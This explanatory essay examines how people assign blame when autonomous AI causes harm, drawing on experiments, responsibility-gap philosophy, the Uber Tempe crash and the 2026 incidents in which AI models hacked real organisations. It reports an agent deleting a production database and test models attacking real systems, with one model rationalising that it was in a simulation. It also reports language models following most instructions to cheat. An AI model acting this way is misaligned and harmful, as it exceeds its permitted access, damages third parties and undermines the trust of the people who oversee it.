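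The two sets of experiments need not conflict. People may put the most blame on whoever freely made the harmful choice and, if it's unclear who that was, guess that it was the agent who seems freer. In Carro and Lagnado's story, the AI chose to hack the bank. In Nyilasy and colleagues' story, it's unclear who misjudged the loans, and most people think of an AI at a bank as working within limits that the bank has set.

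If this rule is right, a machine that clearly makes the only mistake should get as much blame as a human who does. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine et al., 2020) tested such cases. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian while two drivers shared control of it. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved. Participants rated the driver who made the mistake about 60 points higher on a 100-point scale for blame and causal responsibility than the other driver, and which of them was the machine made no reliable difference.

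Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found the same with 628 people, using stories about driving, medicine and the military. In these stories, the humans and machines acted independently, and neither supervised the other. Participants blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and a human's violation affected blame no more than a machine's did.

The rule works less well when both drivers make a mistake. In another set of Awad and Levine's stories, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. The human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies, even though both were clearly at fault. The machine's score (which combined ratings of the car and its manufacturer) was 68 when machines had both roles. When a human had one of the roles, the machine in the other scored between 53 and 57, although it had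 made the same mistake.

So people blame the human when they lack information, but they also discount a machine's mistake when a human made one too. Carro and Lagnado's third experiment, which swapped the roles, suggests the same preference for blaming the human. This preference may come from perceived autonomy, if people see a machine as less free than a human even when it makes a choice in the story.

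The size of the preference is uncertain. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* reports that almost 5,000 people took part in this research on shared driving. In the largest study, which had 2,000 participants, the human scored only 2.6 points higher than the machine, a difference that might be too small to change anyone's mind about a particular crash.

### Whether more blame for the machine means less for people

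If blame were a fixed quantity, making a machine seem more autonomous would always reduce the blame on the humans around it. Nyilasy and colleagues' slider treats blame as fixed, as does any procedure that makes mock jurors divide fault into shares. Rating each party separately shows whether people still think of blame this way when the method doesn't force them to.

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2023) gave participants short accounts of accidents and varied only the label for the machine involved. In one accident, a metal rod impaled a factory worker's shoulder. Half the accounts said that "an autonomous fabrication robot", or something similar, was moving the rod, and the other half said "a fabrication machine". Participants blamed the robots more, by about 0.3 points on a scale from 1 to 7 in each of two experiments. They also credited the robots with more agency, meaning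 abilities such as self-control, and this partly explained the extra blame. They credited neither robots nor machines with feelings.

The label changed two things at once, so the word "robot" might have had an effect without "autonomous". But participants blamed the manager responsible for safety equally under either label. In another experiment, 282 people read about a military robot that shot a civilian girl. A more sophisticated robot drew more blame than a less sophisticated one (3.5 compared with 3.0). Blame on the commanding officer stayed at 5.0, and blame on the operator did not change significantly.

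The path model can explain why the humans were not blamed less. Dawtry and Callan told participants that the manager was "directly responsible" for employees' health and safety. That duty is the same whether the factory uses a robot or a machine. A user who asked an AI for money has no such clear duty, so blame depends much more on whether the user or the AI thought of the crime.

Other experiments do suggest a trade-off. In Meier and colleagues' third study, the more people blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. Kneer and Stuart, in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), told 347 people about a farming robot that used a new fertiliser despite a 20% risk of polluting the groundwater. Participants blamed the robot more when it had some understanding of human health and minds. Kneer and Stuart conclude that participants also blamed the company using that robot less, though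 this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

Even if people did blame the company less, they may not have shifted that blame to the robot. It is more reckless for a company to let a robot with no concept of human health decide about fertiliser than to use a better robot, and people may have been judging the company's choice of robot. In that case, they would blame a company more for deploying a crude machine, whether or not they also blamed the machine.

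These experiments also vary different things that they call autonomy. The first of two experiments in *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) varied only supervision. In its story, an AI system at a hospital wrongly gave a patient low priority, and the patient died. A nurse either had to authorise each of the system's decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no part in them once the system was running. Participants judged the nurse about equally in the first two cases and very differently in the third, presumably because a nurse with no part in the decision could not have corrected it. Participants' ratings of the IT staff and the hospital's board also changed in the third case, but their ratings of the AI's responsibility stayed effectively the same in all three.

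The hospital's AI became more autonomous in that it worked unsupervised, but it made the same classification each time. The AI in the bank story changed from following a plan to choosing one, and the blame it received rose by 27 points. The experiments suggest that people blame a machine more when it chooses the harmful step, whereas its working unsupervised mainly affects how they judge the humans. But the experiments differ in many other ways, and a misclassified patient is a less obvious wrong than a bank robbery.

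People may hold a machine partly responsible even when it makes no choices. In 2023, Longin and colleagues compared car warning systems and found that people assigned some responsibility to a system that used AI but not to a mechanical one, though they regarded both as tools.

Seeming capable can also shield a machine from blame. Kawai and colleagues had 48 people play a game for money against a human, a robot and a computer. They led the players to expect more than they could win, and left the cause of the disappointing result unclear. After the game, people who saw the robot as more able to plan and act were less inclined to think it had caused the result. This is only a correlation in a small sample, but it makes sense. An observer who doesn't know who made a mistake will suspect the less competent party, and machines that seem autonomous often seem competent too. An AI that seems highly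 autonomous might therefore get more blame when a mistake is clearly its own, but less when someone else might have made it.

At PocketOS it was clear which agent chose to delete the volume. If people judged the case as they judged the bank hack with the careless developer, they would blame the companies behind the technology most, then the agent, then the user. Crane's own account is similar, with most of the anger directed at Cursor and Railway.

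But PocketOS had also deployed the agent, a role that the hospital's board had and nobody in the bank story did. The second hospital experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control, and participants held the board and the IT staff more responsible when it did not. People will probably be lenient if they think of Crane as a customer who gave an AI a routine task, but they have reason to be much harsher if they think of Crane as the head of a company that let an agent work near its live database without knowing what its keys gave access to.

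## Whether machine autonomy leaves nobody responsible, or the wrong person

Experiments can predict whom people would blame for the loss of PocketOS's database, but they can't show who deserves the blame. Some philosophers argue that nobody deserves blame if a machine is autonomous enough. Other writers worry that somebody will take the blame for a machine they could barely control.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

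The argument comes from Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) and, in a military version, from Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007). It has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
2. With some machines, no human has enough control or foresight.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
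4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that these machines cause.

To illustrate the first premise, Matthias imagines a NASA technician who steers a Mars rover by remote control. A sandstorm hides the ground, radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the rover falls into a hole. Matthias thinks neither the technician nor anyone else is responsible, so society treats the loss as an accident and shares the cost.

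A machine's operating manual usually settles who is responsible. It describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for the results if the machine works as described, and the manufacturer does if it doesn't. A manual can't do this for machines that learn, because nobody can write down in advance what they will do. A Mars rover, for example, might film the terrain it crosses, record how difficult each stretch was and use these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gathered on Mars.

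Matthias also describes a lift that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower by trial and error, and leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach an optimum, but it can't predict or prevent that particular wait. A system that learns by trial and error has to make mistakes to improve, so its designer must allow them.

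Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it calculates that guarding them would be too great a burden. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and they can't control the choices of a system built to make its own. The commander sent it into battle, but the order did not determine what it did there. Sparrow argues that putting the machine on trial would achieve nothing, because punishment has to make the guilty party suffer, and no foreseeable machine can suffer in a way that would move us. Sparrow thinks a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it, and so concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

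The second premise depends on how autonomous the machine actually is. Sparrow accepts that the weapons of 2007 raised no new problem, since a missile that finds its own way to a target is morally similar to long-range artillery. Believing that a machine acts alone doesn't reduce anyone's control over it, but it can make the premise seem true when it is false. Although hardly anyone could have predicted that a login problem would lead the PocketOS agent to delete a database, anyone who had checked the token could have foreseen that a program holding it might do so for whatever reason.

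### Tracing responsibility back to the decision to use the machine

One reply to the argument is that somebody chose to switch the machine on. Nyholm (2017) points out in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment run by a randomising program can be responsible for the harm it does, even though they can neither predict nor control it.

Sparrow agrees that an officer is responsible for what simple weapons hit. An officer who orders artillery fire, for example, accepts the risk that some shells will go astray. But a weapon that chooses its own targets is supposed to be different from a stray shell, and Sparrow thinks it would be unfair to punish the officer for the weapon's choices.

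This treats the machine's choice as if it were a human's. If a soldier disobeys orders and shoots prisoners, we may excuse the officer partly because the soldier can take the blame. By the third premise a machine can't take the blame, so it is unclear why its choice should excuse the officer. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control fully but too young to be responsible. Yet many people would blame a commander more for sending a child to fight. Sparrow could answer that the commander is to blame for using children at all, which is different from being responsible for each death they cause.

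*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) separates the question of whose conduct a harm reflects from the question of whether those people are to blame. In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses robots that help residents stand up and that adapt to each person's preferences. One resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders. Porter would attribute the harm to the people who delegated the lifting to the robot, including those who designed and approved it for that purpose. They would be to blame if they had been negligent, or if the purpose didn't justify the risk.

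On Porter's account, people are responsible but not to blame for some harms. That may not be a gap, because ordinary machines cause such harms too. If a hidden flaw in the metal made a simple hoist snap and injure Tom, we would call it an accident. With the robot, unlike the hoist, it seems as though someone must be to blame, even if everyone involved took equal care.

Perceived autonomy may explain the difference. Kiener observes in *AI and Responsibility* that a responsibility gap exists only if nobody is responsible and somebody needs to be. The movements of the planets leave no such gap, because nobody thinks that somebody should be responsible for them. The argument above establishes at most that nobody is responsible. A gap also requires the assumption that somebody ought to be responsible for a harm of this kind, and people may find that more convincing when the machine seems to have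 *done* something to the victim. Dawtry and Callan's finding that people blame a "robot" more than a "machine" for the same accident fits this explanation.

### Machines that act under human direction

Nyholm also challenges the second premise more directly, questioning whether these machines act independently at all. The simplest agents on Nyholm's scale pursue a goal in a limited setting, like a robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket. More advanced agents also follow rules, and some have a supervisor who can stop them. Responsible agents can understand criticism and defend or change what they do.

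Nyholm argues that automated cars and military robots are best understood as junior partners in a collaboration, because humans start, supervise and manage them. The question is then which humans are responsible. Two companies answered it differently after crashes in 2016. When one of Google's cars hit a bus, Google said it bore some responsibility. When a Tesla on "autopilot" hit a truck and killed the man inside the car, Tesla emphasised that the customer was "always in control and responsible".

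Nyholm's account gives us a good reason to look for a human before concluding that nobody is responsible. But supervision ranges from a driver with both hands on the wheel to a company that can update the software next month. Someone at PocketOS gave the agent its task, so it was under human direction in one sense, but nobody could have stopped it in nine seconds. If we always look for a supervisor, we may hold someone responsible who had no real control.

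### Whether the machine could be responsible

Other philosophers reject the third premise. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) argues that AI systems can deserve blame. According to Danaher's *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), List has argued that some AI systems are like organisations, which we already hold responsible although they are not people.

The comparison with organisations has a practical weakness, because a company can compensate the victim of an accident and an AI agent can't.

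Perceived autonomy makes people less likely to accept the third premise. In Carro and Lagnado's experiments, people blamed an AI much more when it had chosen the crime itself. Someone who overestimates a machine's autonomy may therefore see no responsibility gap, because they think the machine is guilty.

### No gap, or too many responsible people

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Tigard accepts that machines may not be fit for blame but denies that this leaves a responsibility gap. Danaher summarises the argument in two cases. If we can trace responsibility to a human, there is no gap. If we can't, and the machine isn't fit for blame either, then there is nobody we ought to blame, so there is still no gap.

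The second half of this argument seems hasty. Sparrow thinks that a dead soldier's relatives are entitled to know who is responsible for the death and what that person's reasons were. If nobody can tell them, they lack an answer they were owed, even if blaming any particular person would be a mistake.

*Find the Gap* (2024) agrees with Tigard that people routinely hold each other responsible despite gaps in knowledge and control, which counts against a strict reading of the first premise. But it criticises Tigard for not explaining what justifies these practices. It argues that they are justified because holding people responsible helps to make them more responsible. By that standard, it makes more sense to hold a company responsible for a badly designed system than to hold an employee responsible who can't change it.

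Kiener thinks the usual problem is that too many people are responsible. He relies on a kind of responsibility called *strict moral answerability*. People are answerable in this sense if they caused or contributed to a harm that they had an obligation to guard against, even if they did nothing wrong. His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, and perhaps an apology.

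In the AI version, Carol has written software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the car's owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. The crash would not have happened without both the software and the tyres. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and so are any testers, regulators and interface designers who contributed. None of them is less answerable because others share the responsibility.

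There are too many people to hold all of them answerable in practice, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Kiener's view avoids the responsibility gap by dropping the requirement of control, so it would apply even to a machine that nobody could predict. However, it doesn't give us anyone to blame. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for harms, we wouldn't need blame unless their answers revealed a fault. But an answer is little use if the person who gives it doesn't know what happened. The victim may only be able to reach someone who knows nothing about the system's design, because the people who can explain it may be far from the accident.

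Oimann and Tollon (2024) argue that many of these disagreements come from older disputes in the theory of responsibility. If being responsible is a fact about a person that our practices of holding people responsible are meant to track, nobody may be responsible for some harms. If those practices instead determine who is responsible, people can decide who should answer for a new kind of machine.

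### The retribution gap

In 2016 Danaher described a different problem, which arises because people tend to look for a culprit who deserves punishment when someone is harmed. If a robot caused the harm, it isn't fit for punishment, and perhaps no human deserves it either. Danaher calls this mismatch a *retribution gap*.

A retribution gap could exist even if Tigard is right that nobody ought to be blamed, because people might demand a culprit anyway. It could also persist after the victim has been compensated. Nyholm discusses a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin to make everyone who uses automated cars share the cost of crashes through a tax or compulsory insurance. This would pay the victims, but many people might still want someone punished.

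In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) tested whether people want to punish machines. They gave 3,315 Americans a story from medicine or war in which an AI program, a robot or a human caused harm. The story described the agent as either supervised by a human or completely autonomous. Participants rated the agent on four-point scales, shown here as 0 to 3.

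| Average rating | AI program or robot | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible for the harm | 1.48 | 2.34 |
| Deserves punishment | 1.42 | 2.41 |
| Aware of its actions | 0.54 | 1.92 |

People wanted to punish the machines a fair amount, although they thought the machines were hardly aware of what they were doing. They assigned more responsibility and punishment to completely autonomous agents than to supervised ones. This effect was small and didn't differ detectably between human and machine agents.

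Before reading the story, participants who would judge a machine said what they thought punishing one would achieve. On a scale from −2 to 2, they doubted that it would provide retribution (−0.89) or deter future offences (−0.75). They were mildly optimistic that a machine could reform (0.55). They also opposed letting machines own assets (−0.96), which a machine would need in order to pay compensation.

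Lima and colleagues suggest that people who want to punish a machine may be hoping to reform it. Their data give little support to this, because people who expected machines to reform did not punish them more than others did (r = −0.02). People who thought punishment would deter machines (r = 0.34) or provide retribution (r = 0.28) did punish them more. The wish to punish is therefore less contradictory than the averages suggest, since some of those who wanted punishment also thought it would work. Many other participants assigned the machines no punishment.

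The study is good evidence that people are willing to punish machines, but not that they are left without a human to punish. Participants also rated the people and organisations around the machine, such as its supervisor and manufacturer, and thought they all deserved similar punishment. If blaming a machine doesn't satisfy people, they can easily blame a human instead. How autonomous the machine seemed affected which human they blamed. Participants assigned more responsibility and punishment to the supervisor when the machine was supervised, and more to everyone else connected with it when it was completely autonomous.

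### The moral crumple zone

SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) traces its title phrase to the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, writing in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Sparrow had already warned that armies may punish a commanding officer unfairly if they make the officer responsible for an autonomous weapon.

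The best-known test of the idea is a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while the car drove itself, and had programmed its own system to wait one second before responding to an emergency, to avoid reacting to false alarms. A few months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two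 to one.

Vasquez was looking down until about a second before the crash. Records showed that her phone was streaming a television programme, though her lawyers said she was only listening to it. The board concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its force. It named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little to stop them becoming complacent.

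Prosecutors said in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez had a brake pedal and a few seconds to use it, and her main task was to watch the road, so she is not a clear example of someone who took the blame for a machine she barely controlled. Anyone who argues that she was blameless has to explain away the board's finding about an attentive driver.

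But she had no control over the decisions that made her attention the last safeguard. Uber chose the software, disabled the Volvo's automatic emergency braking and removed the second operator. It also gave her the job of watching for rare failures in a system that usually works, which people do badly. The case suggests that an operator in a moral crumple zone can be at fault and still absorb blame that belongs to other people.

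Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor suspended the company's testing in the state. But the only person convicted of a crime was the safety driver in the car.

### Workers who answer for an AI's decisions

People may also have to answer for a machine when there has been no accident. In *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers who regularly used AI systems. Six worked in healthcare, five in finance and five in management roles or under automated scheduling. Each interview lasted about 90 minutes and took place at work, where participants demonstrated the system they used.

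The doctors made the final decisions themselves and answered for them. The finance workers, by contrast, had to tell customers whether automated systems had approved or refused their loans. One worker said, "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me." Another recalled two friends in similar circumstances, only one of whom got a loan. The only explanation this worker could offer was "Uh, I don't know man, I'm sorry."

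Some finance workers thought the system had missed something important, such as a bankruptcy that followed a medical emergency or natural disaster, but they had few ways to add this information or change the result. Lee and colleagues call this an *accountability-authority asymmetry*, in which workers stay accountable for an outcome after the authority to decide it has moved to the AI.

In the management group, workers could sometimes depart from the system's recommendation but had to justify doing so. A recruiting director said that after the AI had made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending." A worker in this position formally has a choice, but agreeing is safer. If the recommendation turns out badly, the worker will be on record as having accepted it.

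Some workers in the study had to explain decisions they hadn't made, but explaining a decision is different from taking the blame for it. A customer may be angry with a bank and feel sorry for its employee. Lee and colleagues interviewed only workers, so the study can't show how customers or employers judged them. They also chose the three fields as contrasting cases. All the finance workers had to explain the system's decisions and none of the doctors did, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the AI's role from the effect of working in a bank.

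These systems may not have been very autonomous either. The study included software that follows fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues classified each system by its role at work, regardless of how technically independent it was. An employee can therefore be held responsible for a machine's decision even when the machine has little autonomy, if the organisation treats its output as final.

A larger study suggests that the pattern isn't limited to these 16 people. According to SmarterArticles, Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić spent several years researching banking, recruitment and biotechnology, and also found that employers expected workers to defend an AI's decisions. Having to justify these decisions tended to push workers into going along with them, unless the conversations also taught the workers something.

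### When each failure is likelier

A true responsibility gap arises only in the unusual case where nobody could have foreseen the harm even in outline, everyone who built and used the machine took reasonable care, and the risk was worth taking. Neither PocketOS nor Tempe comes close, because in both cases people had left out fairly obvious precautions. As those precautions become standard, true gaps could make up a larger share of accidents, because the remaining accidents will more often be unforeseeable.

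When a machine they see as autonomous causes harm, people probably won't conclude that nobody is responsible. Lima and colleagues' participants held everyone connected with the machine responsible, and Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a careless developer heavily whether or not the AI had chosen the crime. People are more likely to put some of the blame on the machine. Any blame that stays with the machine has much the same practical result as blaming nobody, because no person has to compensate the victim or fix the system.

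A moral crumple zone seems more likely when an organisation has assigned a particular person to supervise the machine or explain what it does. In Lima and colleagues' study, describing a machine as supervised increased the blame on its supervisor. The risk should be greater when outsiders can't easily see what went wrong inside the system, since Nyilasy and colleagues found that people assign more responsibility to a human with an AI teammate when nobody knows which of them made the mistake. Within days of the Tempe crash, the police released video from inside the car that showed Vasquez looking down, but Uber's design decisions became clear only after a long investigation.

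When no human has such a job, people are more likely to spread blame between companies or blame the machine, as they did in the arguments about PocketOS. Organisations that want to prevent this often put one person in charge. SmarterArticles quotes a recommendation to "Name a human accountable for every decision" from a September 2026 article by researchers and consultants. Somebody will then answer for the machine, but if that person can't change what it does or find out why, they will be in the same position as the bank employee who could only apologise.

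## Machine autonomy as an excuse

When an organisation puts a named person in charge of a machine, it becomes harder for anyone there to use "the machine did it" as an excuse. Someone who makes this excuse claims that the machine acted on its own, and concludes, or invites others to conclude, that they are less to blame.

A machine can act on its own without that necessarily making the person in charge of it less to blame. Suppose a shop's pricing agent cuts every price to a penny overnight, though nobody asked it to. A manager who tells the board this is reporting the truth. The report becomes an excuse when the manager cites the agent's independence as a reason for leniency. Whether the excuse is good depends mostly on facts about the manager, such as whether they let the agent change prices without approval or ignored an earlier mistake. A manager who had capped price cuts at 5%, and whose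 cap failed because of a supplier's error, does deserve less blame.

When someone says a machine acted on its own, the wording alone often doesn't show whether they are making an excuse. Crane's remark that the PocketOS agent acted "entirely on its own initiative" may or may not have been one. People can also make this excuse to themselves, to feel better about something they wanted the machine to do.

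### Punishment after a machine's mistake

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) tested whether delegating to a machine helps people avoid punishment. In the experiment, 149 participants at a German university each had five minutes to solve ten logic puzzles. They then chose whether their own answers or a delegate's would count. For one group the delegate was another participant, and for the other it was an algorithm that made as many mistakes as the people in the room. One randomly chosen answer decided whether a third person, the recipient, earned extra money.

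The recipient could raise or cut the chooser's pay by up to €4, and set an amount for each possible case without knowing which had happened. The table shows the average change in the chooser's pay.

| Outcome for the recipient | Possible delegate | Chooser used own answers | Chooser delegated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Human | +€0.73 | +€0.83 | 0.56 |
| Bad | Machine | +€0.85 | +€1.30 | 0.04 |
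| Good | Human | +€2.03 | +€2.09 | 0.72 |
| Good | Machine | +€2.38 | +€2.70 | 0.11 |

After a bad outcome, choosers who had delegated to a machine got about 44 cents more than those who had relied on themselves. Delegating to a human made a difference of only 10 cents, which could easily be due to chance. Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to other people.

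The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They tested each group separately, but the conclusion depends on the difference between 44 cents and 10 cents. Their figures imply a standard error of about 27 cents for that difference, so it could also be due to chance. Rewards also rose by 32 cents when the machine did well. An excuse should help only when something goes wrong, so some recipients may simply have approved of using the algorithm. The average change was positive in every case, so delegating to the machine earned choosers a larger reward rather than sparing them a fine.

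Participants didn't take advantage of the effect, if there was one. In the machine group 56% delegated, compared with 46% in the human group, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Their choices depended mainly on how many puzzles they thought they had got wrong. Feier and colleagues warn that people might behave differently once the leniency becomes widely known.

### Cheating through vague instructions

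An excuse can also change what people do before anyone accuses them. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) asked 597 Americans to report ten die rolls, paying them 1 cent for each point reported. The true rolls were worth 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reports to a machine, and the researchers varied how they instructed it.

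| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| No machine | Reported each roll | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each number | 75% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of example reports, some of them dishonest | 50% |
| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

A second study, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the shares were almost the same.

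Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by *plausible deniability*. People dislike seeing themselves, or being seen, as dishonest, and a dial lets them get dishonest reports without spelling out a lie. This worked even when the machine had hardly any autonomy. In the goal condition, it was a simple program that changed randomly chosen rolls until they added up to the total set by the dial.

Part of the fall to 15% may come from how the researchers counted. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone who moved it one notch from "maximize accuracy" was classed as a partial cheat. But the main findings held when the researchers analysed the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories. The result for rules is a bigger problem for the deniability explanation. Those participants had to state exactly which numbers to misreport, and they were still much less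 honest than people who reported for themselves, which the researchers hadn't expected. Lying may be easier when somebody or something else delivers the lie, even if the instructions aren't vague. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so deniability remains a plausible guess about what people were thinking.

How people give instructions seems to matter more than whether they give them to a machine. In a further study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI. By their own classification, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and this share did not differ reliably between the human and the AI. In a similar experiment on tax, people wanted the AI to declare 83% of their income and the human to declare 85%.

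Human and machine delegates differed much more. Humans followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing lost them money. Four language models followed about 95% of them in the die-roll experiment and 60% in the tax experiment. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently. But a person who gives a dishonest order to another person risks being refused.

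Vague instructions may also reduce blame, as they did for the user in Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking story who asked only for money. Readers had no strong reason to think the user wanted a crime. But someone who sets a dial to "maximize profit" in a die-roll task almost certainly sees that the only way to make more money is to lie. If observers don't notice that difference, people who want a machine to misbehave can get what they want and have part of the blame put on the machine.

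Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegation improved behavior in a game where a group has to pay enough into a common fund to avoid a shared loss. Perhaps people are tempted to be vague mainly when they have something to deny.

### "Rogue" models in the 2026 tests

In July 2026, two AI companies had to explain real harm. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

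Many news reports called the models "rogue". Digital Journal's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026) used the word for OpenAI's models. TechSpot wrote that Anthropic's models "went rogue", and in the next sentence quoted Anthropic's own phrase, a "failure of operational security".

Calling a model rogue could mean that it pursues its own goals, breaks a rule, or does something harmful that nobody wanted. The third meaning fits the Claude incidents. The first doesn't. In a longer assessment published in September, which added a fourth incident, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything and concluded that the models had never stopped working on the exercises they had been given. The second meaning doesn't fit well either, because the instructions didn't state which systems were off limits.

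The assessment describes both the models' conduct and the company's. It faults the models for recklessness and for "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran it from points in the record with clearer signs that the systems were real, it still took harmful actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack.

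Anthropic also lists what people did. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. They ran without the safeguards applied to released models, which is normal for such tests. Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. Its own checks before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

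Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a blocked task was impossible, and another version without them. Staff found the second version more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe that they were in a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on the models' own statements about what they believed, and its new account puts more of the fault on the model. Because Anthropic trained the model, this amounts to admitting a fault in its own product, though a customer who called the model reckless might be making an excuse.

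A developer has a better chance of shifting blame to another company. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the misconfiguration "inside a third-party evaluation environment", which is true but also draws attention to a contractor. All of this is Anthropic's account of its own failure, but METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

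### The dispute over the word

Critics think calling AI "rogue" hides the people involved. The Irish Times' *Humans must always be responsible for AI* (2026) argues that the industry tends to blame its models for working within parameters that staff had set. In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, Higgins (2026) objects to using the word for unexpected actions that nobody had restricted, and thinks it lets companies like OpenAI avoid responsibility. An article on AIhub calls "autonomous behavior" a "terminal explanation", one that seems to account for a failure without identifying anyone responsible.

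In a series of posts, Miers (2026) suggests that companies benefit from the "rogue AI" story because the real one is embarrassing. On this view, engineers moved too fast and misconfigured their own tests, and the models were like a robot dog nudging open a door someone left ajar. Miers still considers it significant that AI can find and combine security flaws faster than any human hacker.

The Associated Press (AP) has advised journalists to avoid humanising AI. *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, Anika Collier Navaroli's column in the Columbia Journalism Review, quotes the AP's recommendation that they explain "what a system does, how well it performs, who built it" and whom it could affect.

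The best argument for reporting the models' conduct is that different models behave differently in the same situation. Anthropic built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident and ran several models in it. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The test settings can't explain that difference. A company choosing an agent to work near its systems would want to know about it. A report that mentioned only a misconfiguration would leave it out and would suggest that better isolation solves the whole problem.

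The critics can reply that people are also responsible for the difference between the models, because people trained them. They are right, so a true report of a model's conduct need not excuse anyone. Writers can also follow the Associated Press's advice and still report the 80%, because the figure describes what a system does.

The experiments give limited support to the critics' claim that the word "rogue" reduces the blame on companies, which the critics mostly treat as settled. In the bank-hacking and factory stories, making the machine seem more autonomous reduced the blame on a user, but not on a careless developer or a safety manager. The word might therefore reduce the blame on a customer whose agent causes damage more than on the company that made the agent. None of these experiments tested the word "rogue" itself, or a developer that readers didn't already know to be careless.

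### The FTC chairman's position

Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sides with the critics. *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, by Zweifel-Keegan, reports that he told a Reuters event on 25 September 2026 that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" He regards humanising language about agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. Brinsa reports a further claim from the event, that when AI companies had said a system slipped out of human control, the records later showed that it had done what it was told.

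This argument works for a tool that does as it is told, but the excuse is most tempting when a tool does something it was not told to do. The Claude models were told to complete an exercise and tried to, but nobody told them to attack real companies. Whether they "did what they were told" depends on whether the phrase refers to the goal or the means.

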